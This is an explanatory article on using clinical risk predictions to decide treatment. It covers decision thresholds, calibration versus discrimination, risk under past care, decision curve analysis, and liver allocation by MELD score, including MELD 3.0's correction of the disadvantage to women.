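# Using risk predictions to decide who is treated: organ allocation, treatment decisions and their safety

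## What it means to treat, or not treat, on a predicted risk

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and test results, to estimate the probability of an outcome or the time until it happens. The outcome might be a heart attack within ten years, death within six months of a cancer diagnosis, or death while waiting for a liver transplant. Doctors make such forecasts in their heads every day, but a model is built from the records of earlier patients and applies the same calculation to everyone.

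Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and add that very few models ever reach routine practice. Developers usually hope their models will guide treatment as well as predict outcomes. The biostatistician Nan van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction under interventions*, cites a review of covid-19 models in which 64% of the papers recommended using their model for treatment decisions.

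### Three ways to act on a prediction

The most familiar use of risk predictions is to treat people at high risk, and the standard example is prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol. Under the US guideline summarised in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), doctors use a set of equations called PREVENT to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* lists the guideline's recommendations by level of risk. At 5% or more, the guideline recommends a lipid-lowering drug. From 3% to just under 5%, a drug is reasonable after doctor and patient have discussed it. Below 3%, the guideline emphasises lifestyle, with exceptions for some people who have high cholesterol or a high 30-year risk. A figure like the 5% here is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at which the treatment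 decision changes.

A hospital can also use a prediction to withhold treatment from patients expected to do badly. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe an invented but realistic cancer centre that offers palliative radiotherapy, radiation meant to ease or slow a cancer that it cannot cure. Because the treatment has side effects and experts have advised using less of it, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook. Doctors similarly use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that they expect to be futile. But the centre's model predicts only survival, and patients who are likely to die soon may still benefit considerably from radiotherapy.

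With a donor liver, the decision is whom to treat first. In the UK, most adults on the liver waiting list are ranked by transplant benefit, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. Suppose Anna would live six months without a transplant and two years with one, while Ben would live eighteen months without one and four and a half years with one. Anna's case is more urgent, but Ben would gain three years of life, compared with her one and a half. Ranking by urgency would give the liver to Anna and ranking by benefit would give it to Ben, even if both rankings used the same predictions.

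A high predicted risk of death can therefore be a reason to treat, as with statins, or a reason not to, as with radiotherapy. For a liver transplant, it depends on whether the risk is of dying without the transplant or after it.

### How researchers build and test a model

To build a model, researchers collect records of patients whose outcomes they already know, choose the characteristics to use as predictors, and fit a formula to the records. In logistic regression, a common method, the formula multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A computer finds the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Machine-learning methods allow more complicated formulas, but researchers fit them to the same kind of records.

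A formula can fit its own data too well, because it matches chance features of those patients along with real patterns. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this problem, known as overfitting, with data on about 20,000 injured patients from a clinical trial. They fitted models for death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models built on small samples and scored on those same samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1.

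Researchers correct for this with internal validation. They rebuild the model on resampled versions of the data and measure how much its score drops on patients outside each sample. In external validation, they test the finished model on new data, perhaps from another hospital or a later year. Collins and colleagues warn against reading too much into the word "validated", because performance varies with place and time, and a model may be called validated after a study in which it did poorly.

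These tests rely mainly on two measures, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not, and researchers usually report it as the AUC, or c statistic. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. An example with ten invented patients and two invented models shows how much a model's performance on one measure can differ from its performance on the other.

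| Patient | Risk of death within a year, model A | Risk of death within a year, model B | Died within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| 6 | 60% | 30% | No |
| 7 | 60% | 30% | No |
| 8 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 9 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | Yes |

The AUC comes from pairing each of the four patients who died with each of the six who lived, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 pairs the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, in 10 the two risks were equal, and in 2 the survivor's was higher. With ties counted as half, the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Model B halves every risk in model A, which keeps the patients in the same order, so its AUC is also 0.71.

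Their calibration differs. Among the patients to whom model A gave a 20% risk of death, one in five died, and among those it gave a 60% risk, three in five died, as predicted. Model B predicted two deaths among the ten patients, but four died. A hospital that treated everyone with a predicted risk above 40% would treat five people if it used model A and nobody if it used model B. Calibration therefore matters wherever a threshold decides treatment, yet, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, researchers check it much less often than discrimination.

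### Risk under past care

The patients in these records had doctors who already followed a treatment policy, meaning a rule or habit, written or not, for deciding which patients receive a treatment. If researchers ignore treatment when they build a model, it predicts what happens to patients who continue to be treated the same way. This is the risk under past care, which van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call the risk "under current care" in *The risks of risk assessment*. They note that few papers describe what that care was.

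In their best-known example, researchers built a model to predict the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia, so that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model put patients with asthma in the low-risk group. These patients had done well because hospitals tended to give them intensive and effective treatment, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. Sending them home would have taken away the treatment that had kept their risk low.

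The same problem can be harder to notice. QRISK3, a model that British general practitioners use when they consider statins, predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Some people in the data started statins during those ten years, and the model's builders did not account for this. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that a person may therefore appear to be at low risk partly because similar people later took statins. That person's risk might not be low without the drug.

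A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Suppose that doctors chose whom to treat using only the characteristics in the model. For patients who share those characteristics,

risk under past care = (share treated × risk if treated) + (share untreated × risk if untreated).

Suppose doctors have been treating 80% of a certain group of patients, and the risk of death is 10% with treatment and 50% without. The group's overall risk is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. A well-calibrated model will predict 18%, and that prediction will stay accurate for new patients as long as doctors keep treating 80% of them. But a doctor deciding whether to treat one of these patients needs to compare the 10% risk with treatment to the 50% risk without it, and 18% is neither. If a hospital interprets 18% as a low risk and stops treating the group, the risk rises to 50%.

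The two separate figures are hard to get from the records, because each patient either had the treatment or did not, so each record contains only one outcome. Nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice, but researchers can estimate it for groups of patients. Looking only at untreated patients can give a misleading estimate, because they usually differed from the rest in ways that led their doctors not to treat them. The EuroSCORE model predicts death after heart surgery, and some have suggested using it to decide whether to operate, but its data include no patients who went without the operation.

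The central difficulty in treating on a predicted risk is that researchers test a model under one treatment policy, and using the model creates another. Once a model is deployed, meaning that doctors use it to make real treatment decisions, they treat some people they would otherwise have left untreated and don't treat others they would have treated. Outcomes change with treatment, so the model's predictions may no longer be accurate. Jørgen Hilden and Dik Habbema wrote in 1987 that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action".

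Acting on a prediction can help patients or harm them, even when the model passed every test on past records. If a model leads doctors to give statins to people who would otherwise have had heart attacks, its predicted risks will turn out too high because the treatment prevented those heart attacks. If it leads doctors to withhold a treatment that would have worked, its predictions of poor outcomes may come true because of that decision.

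### How a donated organ reaches a patient

Transplant services write down their treatment policies, which makes the effect of a change easier to see than in most of medicine. A patient joins the waiting list when a hospital's transplant team decides that a transplant is the right treatment. In the United States about 100,000 people are on the list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Each time an organ becomes available, software built by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) under a federal contract searches the whole list for suitable patients. It ranks them for that organ alone, by factors such as blood type, body size, medical urgency and time spent waiting, as UNOS's *Is it really a list?* explains. The organisation that recovers the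 organ offers it to the first-ranked patient's team, which has one hour to accept or decline. If the team declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

British transplant teams have 45 minutes to respond to a liver offer. Most livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria are offered to a named patient, and the surgeon decides whether to accept. A liver from a donor declared dead after the heart stopped is offered to a transplant centre, which picks the recipient from its own list.

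National transplant bodies, rather than the software or the surgeon, set the order of offers. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network writes the rules through volunteer committees that include transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Organ Procurement and Transplantation* describes how the network makes policy in collaboration with the federal health secretary. In the UK, an advisory group of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, sets the rules for livers, and a change in those rules can completely change the order. Before 2018, a liver went first to the centre in whose zone the donor had died, and the centre then chose a patient by need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the switch to calculated benefit in *Transplant benefit-based offering of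 deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children, after years behind adults in the queue, would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week, as The News International reported in *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

Surgeons still have considerable influence because they can refuse the organs they are offered. ABC News quotes the kidney specialist Syed Ali Husain on a large study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between US centres in how quickly a patient gets a kidney, partly because some centres accept organs that others turn down. A new ranking therefore changes who receives offers, but its effect on who receives transplants depends on which offers the transplant teams accept.

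### Five views on when a prediction may guide treatment

Doctors, statisticians and transplant authorities have come to different conclusions about all this, and five positions stand out.

- Doctors should treat when a well-calibrated risk passes a threshold that reflects the harms and benefits of the treatment.
- Scarce organs should go to the patients most likely to die while they wait.
- Scarce organs should go to the patients who stand to gain the most survival from them.
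- A model should guide treatment only if it predicts the outcome of each option on offer, such as "transplant" and "no transplant".
- Some decisions should not rest on a prediction at all, or should rest on one only within firm limits.

The second and third positions disagree about values, specifically whether need or gain should count for more in allocating a scarce organ. Most of the other disagreements are about evidence: whether researchers can learn a treatment's effect from records in which doctors chose which patients to treat, whether good accuracy after deployment shows that a model is safe, and whether patients do better when their doctors act on predictions. The answers affect what regulators and transplant authorities should check before a model comes into use and what they should monitor afterwards.

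## The case for treating when predicted risk passes a threshold

Doctors usually have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know what will happen to them. Whatever rule they follow, they will treat some people who would have stayed well anyway and leave untreated some who go on to have the outcome. The standard argument for acting on predicted risk is that doctors can weigh the harm of each error by its probability, which a well-calibrated model provides.

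### Where the threshold comes from

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out this balance in 1975 and took it further in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let B be the benefit of treatment to a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and H the harm of treatment to a patient who would not. A patient with risk p has a chance p of gaining B and a chance 1 − p of suffering H. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

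p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%.

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) applies the formula to a patient with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots kill 10% of untreated patients and 2% of those who take anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting. The drugs also cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients who turn out to have no clot. The benefit B is therefore 8 percentage points, the harm H is 1, and the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. A doctor who doubts these figures can try a range. If the benefit is 5 to 15 times the harm, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%, and the choice is clear for any patient whose probability of a clot is outside that range.

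Similar arithmetic shows when another test is worth its own risk. Habbema assumes that venography, an X-ray of the veins with injected dye, settles the diagnosis but kills 0.2% of patients. The test then makes sense if the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%. The doctor should withhold the drugs below that range and give them without further testing above it.

People often value the same benefits and harms differently. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) discusses men whose blood test suggests that they may have prostate cancer. A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer is using a 10% threshold. A younger man with children at school might accept more biopsies, and so a lower threshold. An older man who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one, although Vickers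 and colleagues think it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before a biopsy in this setting.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A model can have a good AUC and still be useless at the threshold that matters. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure that counts the consequences of acting on it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). True positives (TP) are treated patients who would have had the outcome, and false positives (FP) are treated patients who would not. The total gain from treatment is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients n, and replacing H/B with threshold / (1 − threshold), gives

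net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × threshold / (1 − threshold).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have the outcome without treatment. At a 10% threshold, a hypothetical model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Treating the flagged patients has a net benefit of 60/1,000 − (140/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.044. Treating everyone includes all 100 patients who would have the outcome and 900 who would not, for a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0. Treating nobody also has a net benefit of 0, so using the model is better than either alternative.

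For these 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.044 is equivalent to treating 44 people who would have had the outcome and no one else. Put another way, using the model instead of treating everyone spares 760 people an unnecessary treatment but misses 40 who needed it. At this threshold, each miss counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, so the 40 misses offset 360 of the 760, leaving a net reduction of 400 unnecessary treatments.

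A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. The table does the same for the invented patients, assuming doctors treat the same 200 people at every threshold.

| Threshold | Net benefit of treating everyone | Net benefit of treating the 200 flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.044 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.025 |
| 30% | −0.286 | 0 |
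| 40% | −0.500 | −0.033 |

Below a threshold of 5% it is better to treat everyone, because even the 800 unflagged patients have a 5% risk (40 in 800). Above 30% it is better to treat nobody, because the flagged patients' risk is only 30%. Vickers and colleagues warn against using such a curve to pick a threshold. Doctors should first decide which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms and benefits, and then check whether the model beats the alternatives across that range.

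Net benefit also reveals poor calibration that the AUC misses. Models A and B in the earlier table of ten patients had the same AUC, but at a 40% threshold, model A's net benefit is 0.17 and model B's is 0.

The same problem arises when a new model replaces an old one and the threshold stays the same. The PREVENT equations generally give lower risks than those US doctors used before. *A Critical Appraisal of Lipid Management in the Post-Statin Era* (2025) cites modelling in which more than 15 million people would fall below the old 7.5% threshold for statins, with perhaps 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. The 2026 guideline uses lower thresholds of 5% and 3%.

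### Why benefit should grow with risk

To set a threshold, doctors need to know how much a treatment helps, which randomised trials usually report as a relative reduction in risk. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. A person with a 20% risk drops to 15%, a reduction of 5 percentage points, while a person with a 4% risk drops to 3%, a reduction of only 1 point. If the side effects are the same for both, treatment may be worthwhile for the first person and harmful for the second.

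Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The gain equals the harm when patients have a 10% risk of heart attack, because the drug then prevents heart attacks in 1% of them. Pauker and Kassirer's formula also gives a threshold of 10%, with H equal to 1 percentage point and B equal to 9 (10 points of benefit minus 1 point of side effects). If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

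The argument depends on the treatment's relative effect staying roughly steady as risk rises. The Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration checked this in *Blood pressure-lowering treatment based on cardiovascular risk* (2014). It pooled data from 11 trials and divided nearly 52,000 participants into four groups by their predicted five-year risk of a major cardiovascular event, such as a stroke or heart attack.

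| Average predicted five-year risk | Relative reduction with treatment | Events prevented per 1,000 people treated for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 18% | 14 |
| 12.1% | 15% | 20 |
| 17.7% | 13% | 24 |
| 26.8% | 15% | 38 |

The relative reductions are imprecise (the 18% could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%) and show no clear trend, but the number of events prevented nearly triples.

A treatment's relative effect can change over time even when it is similar across risk groups. *A meta-analysis of the long-term effects of antihypertensive therapy* (2026) covers 51 trials and 358,642 people. Lowering systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, by 5 mmHg produced a relative reduction in major cardiovascular events of 12% in each of the first two years, but 3% in the fifth year and 6% after that. A doctor who applied the early figure to a ten-year risk would overstate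 the benefit.

### Treating by risk or by blood pressure

For decades, guidelines told doctors to start blood pressure drugs when a patient's blood pressure passed a limit. This rule is inefficient if the drugs' relative effect is much the same for everyone, because people with the same blood pressure can have very different risks depending on factors such as age, smoking and diabetes. *Blood pressure-lowering treatment strategies based on cardiovascular risk versus blood pressure* (Karmali, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2018) measured how inefficient the rule is.

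The researchers used individual records of 47,872 participants in 11 trials, which had randomly assigned people to a drug or a placebo, or to more or less intensive treatment. Over a median of four years, 3,566 participants had a major cardiovascular event. The researchers ranked everyone by predicted five-year risk and, separately, by systolic blood pressure. For each possible cut-off, they calculated how many events would be prevented if doctors treated everyone above it and nobody below. They estimated the risk without the extra treatment from the control groups, and the relative effect of treatment from the randomised comparison among people above the cut-off.

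Treating the 33,891 people with a systolic pressure of at least 150 mmHg prevented 698 events. Ranking people by risk prevented as many events by treating 24,225 people, or 29% fewer. Treating 33,891 people by risk prevented 809 events, or 16% more. Compared with a cut-off of 160 mmHg, the advantage grew to 35% fewer people treated or 38% more events prevented. Compared with 140 mmHg, ranking by risk prevented only 3% more events, with no statistically significant reduction in the number of people treated. At that level both rules treat about four-fifths of the sample, so they select mostly the same people.

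Across all cut-offs, ranking people by predicted risk scored 0.71 and ranking them by blood pressure scored 0.54, on a scale where treating people at random scores 0.5. Even ranking by age alone did slightly better than ranking by blood pressure.

This is stronger support than most prediction models have, because the estimate of benefit came from randomised comparisons. However, the two strategies were compared by calculation and have not been tested against each other in a trial. Karmali and colleagues think such a trial unlikely because it would need so many participants. The comparison also favoured their risk equation, since researchers had built it from the placebo groups in the same data. With the older Framingham equation, which was developed elsewhere but recalibrated to these trials, the scores were 0.66 and 0.59. Risk ranking showed no advantage among people with diabetes, and blood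 pressure seemed the better guide for people who already had cardiovascular disease. Few participants had a five-year risk below 5%, so the results provide little evidence about the low-risk people for whom the decision is often hardest.

Guidelines have only partly adopted this idea. Under the 2025 US guideline, which *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline* summarises, people with a blood pressure of 130/80 or more should start drugs if their ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 7.5%, or if they have certain conditions such as diabetes. Others first try lifestyle changes for three to six months. Rahimi, Nazarzadeh and Rodgers (2025), in *Advancing Risk-Based Approaches in Blood Pressure Management*, calculate that the risk score leads to immediate treatment for only about 1% of US adults. Another 11% have a risk below 7.5%, but most of them would start drugs later, because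 only about a fifth of such people reach the blood pressure target without drugs.

Rahimi and colleagues want risk to count for much more in deciding whom to treat and how intensively. They also note that no trial evidence directly shows what the drugs do for people at low risk, since even the lowest-risk group in the pooled trials had a ten-year risk of about 10%. If the usual relative effect holds at a 5% risk, doctors would have to treat about 70 people to prevent one event by lowering systolic pressure from 135 to 120 mmHg, or about 200 by lowering it only to 130.

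### What the argument assumes

The formula requires the patient's risk without treatment. Pauker and Kassirer were writing about the probability that a patient already has a disease, such as a clot, which does not depend on what the doctor does next. But the probability of a heart attack in the next ten years depends on the treatment the patient receives during that time. Risk under past care can therefore be lower than the untreated risk, as with QRISK3 and statins.

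How much this matters depends on the treatment. Suppose a person's risk without statins is 11%, and half of the similar people in the data took statins that cut their risk by a quarter. The model will predict a risk of about 9.6%, which puts the person just below a 10% threshold. That mistake does little harm, because the benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal so close to the threshold. But in the earlier example of a group with an 18% risk under past care and a 50% risk without treatment, the same mistake could be fatal. The threshold argument is strongest in prevention, where treatments have modest effects and untreated risk can be estimated approximately from placebo groups.

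Treating above a risk threshold also requires that benefit rise with risk, which it does not always do, as in the earlier example of the cancer centre that rations radiotherapy by predicted survival. Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 31 analyses that compared a treatment's effect across levels of predicted risk. In 13, only the absolute benefit varied with risk, as expected under the standard argument. In another 10, the relative effect varied too. It was greater at high risk in five, confined to people at medium risk in three, and confined to those at the lowest risk in two. The remaining eight reported no variation, and some came from trials in which the treatment had not worked overall.

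High-risk patients can gain the most from a treatment even when its relative effect weakens as risk rises. In a trial of icosapent ethyl, a drug derived from fish oil, people in the lowest-risk quarter had about 40% fewer cardiovascular events and those in the highest-risk quarter about 20% fewer, though the difference could have been chance. The absolute reduction was still larger in the highest-risk quarter, at about 6 percentage points compared with 4 in the lowest (*Effects of icosapent ethyl according to baseline residual risk*). Some researchers, including Inoue (2025) in *The High-benefit Approach*, would rather predict each patient's benefit directly.

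A single threshold for everyone also assumes that benefit and harm are the same for all patients. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) lists the premises of Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 paper, which include that the patient has at most one illness and that treatment does the same harm to the sick and the well. Often neither premise holds for real patients. Suppose a drug cuts risk by 25% and causes serious bleeding in 1% of most patients but 6% of frail ones. If a bleed is as bad as the event the drug prevents, the threshold for most patients is 4%. A frail patient with a 20% risk is far above that threshold, but the drug would lower that risk by only 5 percentage points while adding a 6% risk of serious bleeding. Doctors can use a different threshold for frail patients if they know who bleeds more. A decision curve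 doesn't identify those patients, because at each threshold it applies the same ratio of harm to benefit to everyone.

Age causes a related difficulty because young people have low ten-year risks but many years in which to benefit. In a 2014 editorial quoted by MDedge, Paolo Verdecchia and Gianpaolo Reboldi argued that doctors should not deny younger patients treatment on the grounds that the expected absolute benefit is small. One remedy is to predict risk over a longer period. *Comparison of different long-term cardiovascular disease risk prediction horizons* (2026) found that choosing people for preventive drugs by their risk up to age 80 or 95 gained more years free of cardiovascular disease than choosing them by 30-year risk.

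### Decisions without a model

Defenders of thresholds also argue, more generally, that doctors who work without a model are predicting too. Pauker and Kassirer called the physician's own estimate of probability a principal factor in the decision to treat, test or wait. Selby and colleagues observe that medical practice already reserves costly or risky treatments for patients at higher risk. Even a rule such as "treat above 150 mmHg" is based on a prediction that people above the line will gain more than people below it. Karmali and colleagues found that rule less efficient than a risk score for most of the people they studied.

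Unaided judgment can also go wrong in the same ways as a model. A doctor who withholds treatment because a patient looks unlikely to survive may cause the expected death, and usually no one has recorded the forecast so that it can be checked. Gouvernet and colleagues note that people handle probabilities poorly, and that a formal method gives a medical team something definite to discuss and guards against some intuitive biases.

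This reply is convincing when the alternative is a cruder rule, but less so when the doctor knows something important that the model leaves out, such as the patient's frailty. Habbema expected experienced doctors to do the full calculation only occasionally and otherwise to apply its principles informally. He also thought doctor and patient should depart from the calculated answer, sometimes radically, when it omits something that matters to the decision.

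## The case for giving organs to those most likely to die waiting

A risk threshold works when there is enough treatment for everyone above it. There are too few donor livers for that, so a transplant service has to rank patients. One view is that it should treat the patient in most danger first, as an emergency department does. Someone who will otherwise die this month cannot wait for the next organ, and a healthier patient probably can.

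Suppose one liver arrives today and another in three months. Without a transplant, Carol has a 60% chance of dying in those three months and David has a 5% chance. Giving Carol the first liver therefore leaves a 5% chance that one of them dies waiting, compared with 60% if David gets it. This argument for treating the sickest first weakens when new patients join the list faster than livers arrive, because David may keep losing his place to sicker newcomers until he is as ill as Carol was.

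### From a shunt procedure to the waiting list

Ranking by urgency requires an estimate of how soon each patient would die without a transplant. The United States once judged this by whether the patient was in intensive care, on a ward or at home, and by time on the list (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*). From 1996 it used the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score, which gives one to three points for each of five signs. Two of them, fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver disease, depend on a doctor's judgment.

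The replacement came from research on a shunt procedure used in some people with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver. Doctors open a channel through the liver to relieve pressure in the veins that supply it. In 2000, Malinchoc and colleagues published a model that predicted death within three months of this procedure from the cause of the cirrhosis and three blood tests. The tests measured creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears; and the INR, which rises when blood is slow to clot.

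Researchers later found that almost the same formula predicted deaths among people waiting for a liver. They multiplied its weights by ten, stopped distinguishing between causes of cirrhosis, and called the result the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling bilirubin adds 2.6 points whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. According to *Comparison of Mortality Prediction*, results below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. The 6.43 is left over from the old term for the cause of disease. Every patient now gets it, so it doesn't affect how patients are ranked.

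The US adopted MELD in 2002 and added sodium to the formula in 2016, according to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means greater urgency. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in eight European countries including Germany and the Netherlands, adopted MELD in December 2006. Researchers have since refitted the formula to Eurotransplant's own patients, producing ReMELD-Na. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* tests ReMELD-Na and the current US version, MELD 3.0, on patients in Germany.

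### MELD 3.0 and a worked example

The United States switched to MELD 3.0 in July 2023. The new formula adds sex and albumin, a protein that the liver makes:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

The two terms that multiply one test result by another reduce the points for patients with bad results on both. Creatinine now counts only up to 3.

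Take an invented patient, Elena, with cirrhosis and the results below.

| Item | Elena's result | Points in the original MELD | Points in MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 5.24 | 6.32 |
| INR | 1.8 | 6.58 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL | 3.88 | 4.52 |
| Sodium | 131 mmol/L | – | 4.92 |
| Albumin | 2.8 g/dL | – | 1.30 |
| Combined terms | – | – | −2.52 |
| Female | Yes | – | 1.33 |
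| Constant | – | 6.43 | 6.00 |
| **Total** | | **22.13, rounded to 22** | **27.21, rounded to 27** |

Elena's place on the list depends on how her score compares with other patients' scores. Those all change too, so her rise from 22 to 27 does not by itself move her up. A man with identical results would score 26.

### The advantages of a short formula

Anyone with Elena's blood results can calculate the same score. A doctor cannot raise it by admitting her to intensive care or by describing her confusion as worse than it is. OPTN also limits how hospitals choose among test results. When a hospital sends in new results before they are due, the results must all come from the same 48 hours. OPTN (2025) reports that members of its liver committee thought this rule was probably meant to prevent cherry-picking.

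The forecast also covers a short period, so researchers can soon check it against what happened. Among US candidates listed from 2016 to 2018, MELD 3.0 predicted death within 90 days with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the previous version. A service that ranks patients by benefit, as the UK does for livers, must also predict how long each patient would live with the transplant, and it may take years to learn whether that forecast was right.

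A more complicated formula might save more lives. In 2018, Bertsimas and colleagues used machine learning to build a model called OPOM from the same kind of data. In a simulation of US liver allocation, it led to fewer deaths than MELD in every group of patients they examined. The United States chose MELD 3.0 instead because it was easier to verify and understand, and only OPOM's own developers had tested their model. Dale and colleagues also warn that a machine-learning model can reproduce disparities in its training data. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't settle how many more patients might die under the simpler score.

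Supporters of allocation by urgency also value the fact that MELD does not include age. A 65-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same test results have the same score, so nobody has to decide whose later years are worth more. US kidney allocation, by contrast, gives the best fifth of donated kidneys preferentially to the patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant, a prediction that depends partly on age and diabetes. Dale and colleagues criticise the US system for applying inconsistent ethical standards to different organs. Some of the difference has a practical reason, since dialysis can keep many kidney patients alive for years and no machine does the same for liver patients.

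### Why women scored too low

Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's creatinine tends to be lower than a man's when their kidneys are working equally badly. If her result is 1.2 and his is 1.5, the original formula gives her 2.1 fewer points.

Specialists first noticed around 2008 that women on the liver transplant waiting list were more likely than men to die and less likely to get a transplant, the surgeon Julie Heimbach said in Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022). She considered creatinine the main cause and height a smaller one. The corrected formula, MELD 3.0, did not take effect until 2023. Researchers had already calculated that it would have given significantly higher scores to 8.8% of the people who died waiting in 2019, particularly women. Their simulation predicted about 20 fewer waiting-list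 deaths a year, according to Stanford Medicine's *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants* (2022).

In the year after the change, the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from about 14% to 9%, according to AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*. Men's share also fell, from 9.9% to 7.7%, partly because new technology had made more livers usable, so the score does not account for all of the women's improvement. SRTR's (2024) analysis of the national registry found that men and women now received transplants at equal rates, but it found a smaller drop in deaths and removals from the waiting list for sickness, from 20.6 to 19.6 per 100 person-years among women and from 17.8 to 17.5 among men.

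Women's gain in access to transplants under MELD 3.0 may not have lasted. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (2025) analysed 60,159 candidates. Before MELD 3.0, women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's. Women's odds rose by 36% relative to men's when it was introduced, but the estimated gain had fallen to 18% three months later. By the end of the study the estimate was below zero, which would put women further behind men than before.

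When the researchers adjusted for height, the difference between the sexes disappeared. A short patient often cannot take a liver from a large donor, whatever her score. More accurate predictions of death will not solve this problem, but giving short patients priority for smaller livers might. US lung allocation already gives extra points to candidates whose height makes a suitable donor hard to find.

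### Patients whose danger the score misses

Some patients need a transplant urgently even though their blood tests are fairly good. The main example is patients with liver cancer, whose livers may still work well while the tumour grows. If the cancer spreads, a transplant can no longer cure it. A hospital can therefore request an exception score for these patients. Liver specialists on the National Liver Review Board decide whether to grant it, as OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains.

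Most exception scores depend on the median MELD score of recent transplant recipients around the donor's hospital, which OPTN last updated in March 2026 (*Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25*, 2026). A standard liver-cancer exception is three points below that median. If the median is 28, a liver-cancer patient whose blood tests give a score of 10 is ranked with a score of 25.

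Critics object that this brings judgment back into a system designed to avoid it. Unlike other patients' scores, the 25 is also based on how high a score a patient needs to compete for a liver locally, not directly on the patient's own risk of death. Dale and colleagues cite research in which cancer patients with exception points did better after transplant than patients without them, and call for reassessing such points to avoid overcorrecting.

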